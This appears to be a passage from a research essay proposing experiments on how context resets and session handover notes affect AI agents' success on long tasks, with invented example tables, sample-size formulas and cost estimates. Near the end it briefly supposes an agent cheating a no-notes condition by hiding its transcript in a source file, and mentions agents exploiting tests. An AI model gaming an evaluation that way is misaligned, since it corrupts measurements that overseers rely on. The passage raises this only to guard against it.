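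The high success rate for monitoring suggests that a long running time alone needn't be an obstacle. A training run can last for days, and an agent watching it may need to compare new readings with old ones. But automatic systems usually log those readings, and the goal is clear, so the agent depends less on its own notes than it would in the billing migration.

The reasons for human interventions could distinguish missing context from the other causes, but OpenAI's published figures give only the number of interventions. A researcher who steps in may be supplying a forgotten fact, clarifying the goal or correcting a bad decision, and all three would be counted as the same kind of assisted success.

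Even if missing context is the main cause, the logs would still be relevant to work that depends on notes, because a session that follows a handover can lack the same kind of knowledge about a project.

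## Which measurements would show whether the two trends differ?

To learn whether work that depends on notes falls behind METR's trend, researchers need to measure how much each handover lowers the success rate and whether the loss is smaller in newer models. They could give agents the same tasks with and without forced resets, then repeat the comparison for several model releases. A reset here always means a hard boundary.

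### Four versions of the same job

Suppose researchers shorten the billing migration to a task that would take a person eight hours and that an agent can finish within one context window. They run it under four conditions. In three of them, the scaffold resets the context at four fixed milestones, which splits the job into five sessions, but the code carries over from each session to the next. The success rates in the table are invented.

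| Condition | What a new session starts from | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous context | No resets | 60% |
| Resets with expert notes | The code and a person's notes | 56% |
| Resets with the agent's notes | The code and the agent's own notes | 49% |
| Resets without notes | The code alone | 35% |

These rows differ only in their sessions. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the number of steps as a property of the task and memory as a property of the system around the model.

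The fall from 60% to 49% is the full effect of working from notes instead of an unbroken context. If the agent wrote notes as well as the expert does, it would recover seven of those eleven percentage points. It loses the other four because it doesn't use good notes well, or because even good notes leave something out. The gap between 49% and 35% is how much the agent's notes add to what it can work out from the code.

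The expert should be someone who has already finished the job and knows what later sessions need, but they should write down only what the agent had found by that point. If the agent never discovered that the old invoices are in Canadian dollars, an expert who mentioned it would be helping with the migration itself.

The resets also have to come at milestones. If the scaffold cleared the context after every 200,000 tokens, an agent that got stuck would use more tokens and go through more resets. Failing runs would then have more handovers even if the handovers did no harm.

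The continuous condition may not perform best. Zheng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents*, warn that keeping the full history can make an agent less accurate as well as more expensive. Their method carries forward a short account of the agent's current understanding and stores the original evidence so the agent can retrieve it. A fifth condition, with both notes and a searchable log of earlier sessions, would show how much of any loss comes from discarding the evidence.

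### Swapping the writer and the reader

A newer model might write better notes, use them better, or be better at migrating databases. Researchers can separate these possibilities by having one model continue from another's notes.

Both models need to start from the same half-finished work, because differences in the code could also affect their success rates. The researchers therefore record the first half of the job once and have the older and newer models each write notes from that record. Each model then finishes the job from the same files, once with each set of notes and once with the full record. The success rates are again invented.

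| Model that finishes the job | Full record | Older model's notes | Newer model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 60% | 48% | 54% |
| Newer | 80% | 64% | 72% |

The newer model succeeds more often in every column, but mostly because it is better at the work. Both models succeed a fifth less often with the older model's notes than with the full record, and a tenth less often with the newer model's notes. In this example, the newer model writes better notes than the older one but is no better at reading them. The mixed results of sharing memory in Slay the Spire 2 suggest that each model might do best with its own notes. If so, changing models in the middle of a project would make the existing notes less useful.

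### Estimating the handover loss

If a job has *n* resets, S₀ is the success rate without them and Sₙ the rate with them, then the handover loss is

e = ln(S₀/Sₙ) / n

A fall from 60% to 49% over four resets gives ln(60/49)/4, or about 0.05 per reset. Of this, about 0.033 (ln(56/49)/4) comes from the agent's notes being worse than the expert's, and about 0.017 (ln(60/56)/4) would remain with expert notes.

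The number of runs needed to detect a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ is roughly

N = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

per condition. The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For 60% and 49%, N is about 320 independent runs in each condition.

With 320 runs per condition, the 95% interval for the loss would run from about 0.015 to 0.086, which is enough to show that handovers do some harm but too wide to show how much. In the two-rate model, with eight hours of work per session, the ceiling on the horizon would be about 370 hours at the low end of that interval and about 64 hours at the high end.

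More resets make the effect easier to see. With eight resets instead of four, the same loss per reset would reduce success from 60% to 40%, and about 95 runs per condition would be enough to detect it. But shorter sessions leave less to pass on, so the loss per reset might shrink.

Pairing runs by task also reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once without resets and once with them. It passes 46 both ways, 14 only without resets and 3 only with them, and fails the remaining 37 both ways. The success rates are still 60% and 49%, but the comparison depends only on the 17 tasks with different results. If results agree this often, about 110 tasks are enough to detect the difference, with each task run once in each condition.

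Running a few tasks many times is a poor substitute for running many different tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks and gives less weight to repeated runs of the same task, because they so often end the same way. If the correlation between their outcomes were 0.6, six runs of one task would give as much information about the average success rate as one and a half runs of different tasks. Related tasks are also partly redundant, so forty variations on a database migration would give much less information than forty different projects. Nguyen and Fithian group METR's tasks into 79 families and treat the family as the unit when they calculate uncertainty.

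Long tasks are the scarce item. METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite, after doubling their number.

### Experiments that already do part of this

*NavHarness* (2026) comes close to this design, using agents that navigate houses over a series of tasks. In its main condition, each task starts a new session that reads a handover from the last one, a record of the run and notes on the house. One comparison condition continues a single conversation across all tasks, and another starts each task with no memory. These match three of the design's four conditions, leaving out the one with expert notes. The sessions with notes use about 20,000 tokens each. The continuous conversation fills its window of about a million tokens near the twentieth task and is then compacted, so from that point it has handovers too.

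*Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) removed different kinds of information from an agent working on 40 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop computer use. When the agent lost its record of goals, constraints and open requirements, its rate of full success fell from 22.5% to 17.5%, or from nine tasks to seven. By the formula above, reliably detecting this difference would take about 1,000 independent runs per condition. The partial score fell much further, from 56% to 44%. When the agent instead lost direct access to the results it had already produced, its partial score fell to 45% and it needed 24% more calls, because it had to recover or redo earlier work. A reset experiment should therefore record partial scores and resource use, or it will miss handovers that lose a day of work without making the project fail.

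Serval's test with 400 numbered records has the most careful controls, although it took place within a single context. In a further experiment, he put irrelevant text before every message, and the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs. When he also gave it the exact count each time, it never lost count. When he replaced the count with neutral filler of the same length, the model lost count in 19 runs, so the extra length alone can't explain the benefit. A single reminder after the first mistake was much less reliable: of the 15 runs that needed one, only 8 stayed correct for five steps, and 4 of those went wrong again later.

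Serval also found that a note can help one part of a task and damage another. A list of the codes the model had already seen made it better at spotting repeats, but it then lost count in all 20 runs. He could see this only because he scored the parts separately. He had to replace his original scoring, which gave each line one label, because one kind of error could hide another. Researchers who reset an agent in the middle of the migration should likewise score the currency rule, the converted tables and the yearly totals separately. Serval's results come mostly from one small model working without extended reasoning, and he supplied the correct count himself, so they are little evidence of how well agents write their own notes.

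### Following the gap over several releases

To compare growth rates, researchers have to estimate two horizons for each release, one with resets and one without, and track the ratio between them. Sessions should either cover the same amount of human work for every release or grow with the context window, in which case researchers should report the result separately.

Researchers should also write down in advance how they would interpret each pattern of results. The next table does this with the inputs of the two-rate model, showing the horizon with resets as a share of the horizon without them.

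| Pattern | First release | After one doubling | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal slopes, no discount | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equal slopes, fixed discount | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Slower growth with resets | 73% | 66% | 58% | 50% |
| Flattening towards a ceiling | 73% | 58% | 41% | 26% |
| Handovers improve faster than the rest | 73% | 85% | 92% | 96% |

Four of the five rows start at the same value, so one model isn't enough to show whether the two trends differ. Three doublings take about eleven months at the pace given in Faisal's account of METR's November results.

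The ratios must also be fairly precise. If each one were uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, four releases spaced one doubling apart would only just distinguish a ceiling from a fixed discount. To distinguish slower growth from a fixed discount, the uncertainty could be no more than a factor of about 1.3. With a slope of b = 0.8 and the same agreement between paired runs as before, that precision takes about 220 tasks close to the agent's horizon. Each release would need 440 runs, for a total of 1,760 across all four.

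Testing one model under two conditions should measure the difference between them more precisely than testing a different model under each. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, notes that comparisons between models have somewhat smaller error bars than estimates of a single model's horizon, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. One model tested under two conditions should succeed and fail on the same tasks even more often.

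A ratio is also less sensitive to changes in the statistical method. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons more than earlier ones. If a correction lowered only the newest horizon by 20%, three doublings in 10.8 months would become 2.7, and the doubling time would rise from 3.6 to 4.0 months. The same correction would also lower the newest horizon measured with resets, so most of its effect on the ratio would cancel out.

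The shape of the success curve is harder to deal with. Nguyen and Fithian let task difficulty rise unevenly with the time a human needs, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They see no reason why difficulty should rise in a straight line for longer tasks either. If it also barely rose between 40 and 80 hours, a small handover loss could halve an agent's horizon in that range and hardly change it elsewhere. The gap between the two trends would then seem to widen and close as models passed through that range, even if their notes stayed the same.

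Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also suggests a way around this problem. It uses item-response theory, a statistical method from school testing that estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Researchers could enter every model as two candidates, one with resets and one without, and check whether the difference in ability between them grows from release to release. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores, once rescaled, were almost identical to METR's horizons. Because these scores can be estimated from the results alone, researchers could start this test before anyone had timed people on the longest tasks. They would also need to check that resets make all tasks harder by a similar amount, because one ability score can't describe an agent that copes well with resets in coding and badly in research.

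### One task at several lengths

Zhao asks for experiments that use longer and longer portions of the same job, with repeated runs of each. The migration could have versions of 10, 40 and 160 hours, with hidden tests at the end of each. If researchers also varied session length, the number of handovers would no longer depend only on task length.

| Version of the migration | Resets with 10-hour sessions | Resets with 5-hour sessions |
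|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0 | 1 |
| 40 hours | 3 | 7 |
| 160 hours | 15 | 31 |

Moving across a row adds handovers without adding work, and moving down a column adds both. Comparisons across a row are therefore useful for tasks too long for one context window, which can't be run without resets. The researchers can run the 40-hour version with three resets and with seven, and estimate the loss per reset as ln(S₃/S₇)/4. This works only if a reset does the same harm after five hours of work as after ten. With the inputs of the two-rate model, success would fall from 43% with three resets to 35% with seven, and detecting the difference would take about 610 unpaired runs per condition. The 160-hour version would be of little use at first, because agents would fail it nearly every time.

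The same set-up can test the prefix assumption, which is that a long task begins like a short one. Forecasts from short tasks to long ones depend on it. In one group of runs, agents get the instructions for all 160 hours of work and stop after 40. In another, they get the first 40 hours of work as a complete job. If both groups do equally well on the same hidden tests, the assumption holds.

Zhao also suggests planting errors. Researchers could change the progress file to say that every invoice is in Canadian dollars, not just the old ones, and count how many sessions pass before an agent corrects the error. Runs with the unaltered file would show how often the agent makes that mistake without the planted error.

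Zhao's warnings about shared faults and selective reruns also apply to new experiments, so each batch should contain runs from every condition. Researchers also shouldn't drop tasks that every model passes or every model fails, because doing so made a constant hazard appear to fall in one of Zhao's worked examples.

### Human times, scaffolds and cheating

A person who does the migration alone keeps what she learns, so her time is the natural measure of the task's length. Researchers could also have five engineers do it in relay, each with only the files and notes of the one before. If the relay took 11 hours instead of 8, the extra three hours would be the time people lose to handovers, which researchers could compare with the agents' losses. But the task should count as eight hours in every condition. Counting it as 11 hours for the runs with resets would raise that horizon by 38% and almost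 exactly cancel the drop to 73% in the table above.

Scaffolds will change between releases too. METR found that its move to a new evaluation system in January explained a relatively small share of the changes in its estimates. The scaffold probably matters more when it controls what information carries over to the next session. Researchers could run every model in one fixed scaffold, and also in the best one available when that model was released. If the gap closed only with the newer scaffolds, the improvement would be due to the software around the model. Researchers would need to keep older models available and test each model promptly. METR already warns that it may skip some releases because its capacity is limited.

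An agent that expects a reset might cheat by copying its conversation into a source file, which would give it very long notes in the condition that is supposed to have none. Someone has to check for hidden transcripts, but ordinary code comments should stay, since any programmer would leave them. Reviewers who judge whether an agent exploited the tests shouldn't know which condition a run came from.

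### The price, and a way to reduce it

The 1,760 runs of the slope test would cost $17.6 million at $10,000 each, the limit METR set for its five-day NanoGPT runs. They would cost $1.76 million at $1,000 each, which may be enough for tasks the length of a working day. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, so $17.6 million would buy about 7,300 days of such use.

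Expert notes would add human labour. If an expert needed two hours to read the agent's work and write each handover, four handovers on each of 110 tasks would take 880 hours. A study could reasonably run all four conditions on one or two models, and only the continuous context and the agent's own notes on the rest.

Researchers can reduce the cost further by branching. They run the first half of a task once, save the files and the context, and continue from that point under all four conditions. The four runs then cost as much as two and a half full ones. The branches also share early decisions and mistakes, so any difference between them comes from the handover or from chance in the second half. However, each branch tests only one handover, and a false entry in the notes may not cause problems until after several.

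### What developers could publish from existing logs

If OpenAI reported the number of compactions and fresh contexts alongside its success rates by task length, readers could compare four-hour tasks that fit into one session with four-hour tasks that needed three. This comparison would show whether handovers between sessions contribute to the gap that Naam describes. OpenAI could also report how often people stepped in to repeat information from an earlier session.

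METR's public data for the January suite cover about 24,000 runs. Without rerunning any agents, METR could also add a column showing how often the scaffold compacted or cleared the context in each run. Outsiders could then check how much of the measured trend already includes soft boundaries.

Developers can't tell from logs alone whether handovers cause failure, because a struggling agent works longer and fills its context more often. But they control when their scaffolds compact the context. For a small share of internal tasks, they could choose the threshold at random, for example 200,000 or 400,000 tokens, and compare the success rates of the two groups. This would assign extra handovers at random, and the developers wouldn't have to pay for extra runs because their researchers wanted these tasks done anyway.
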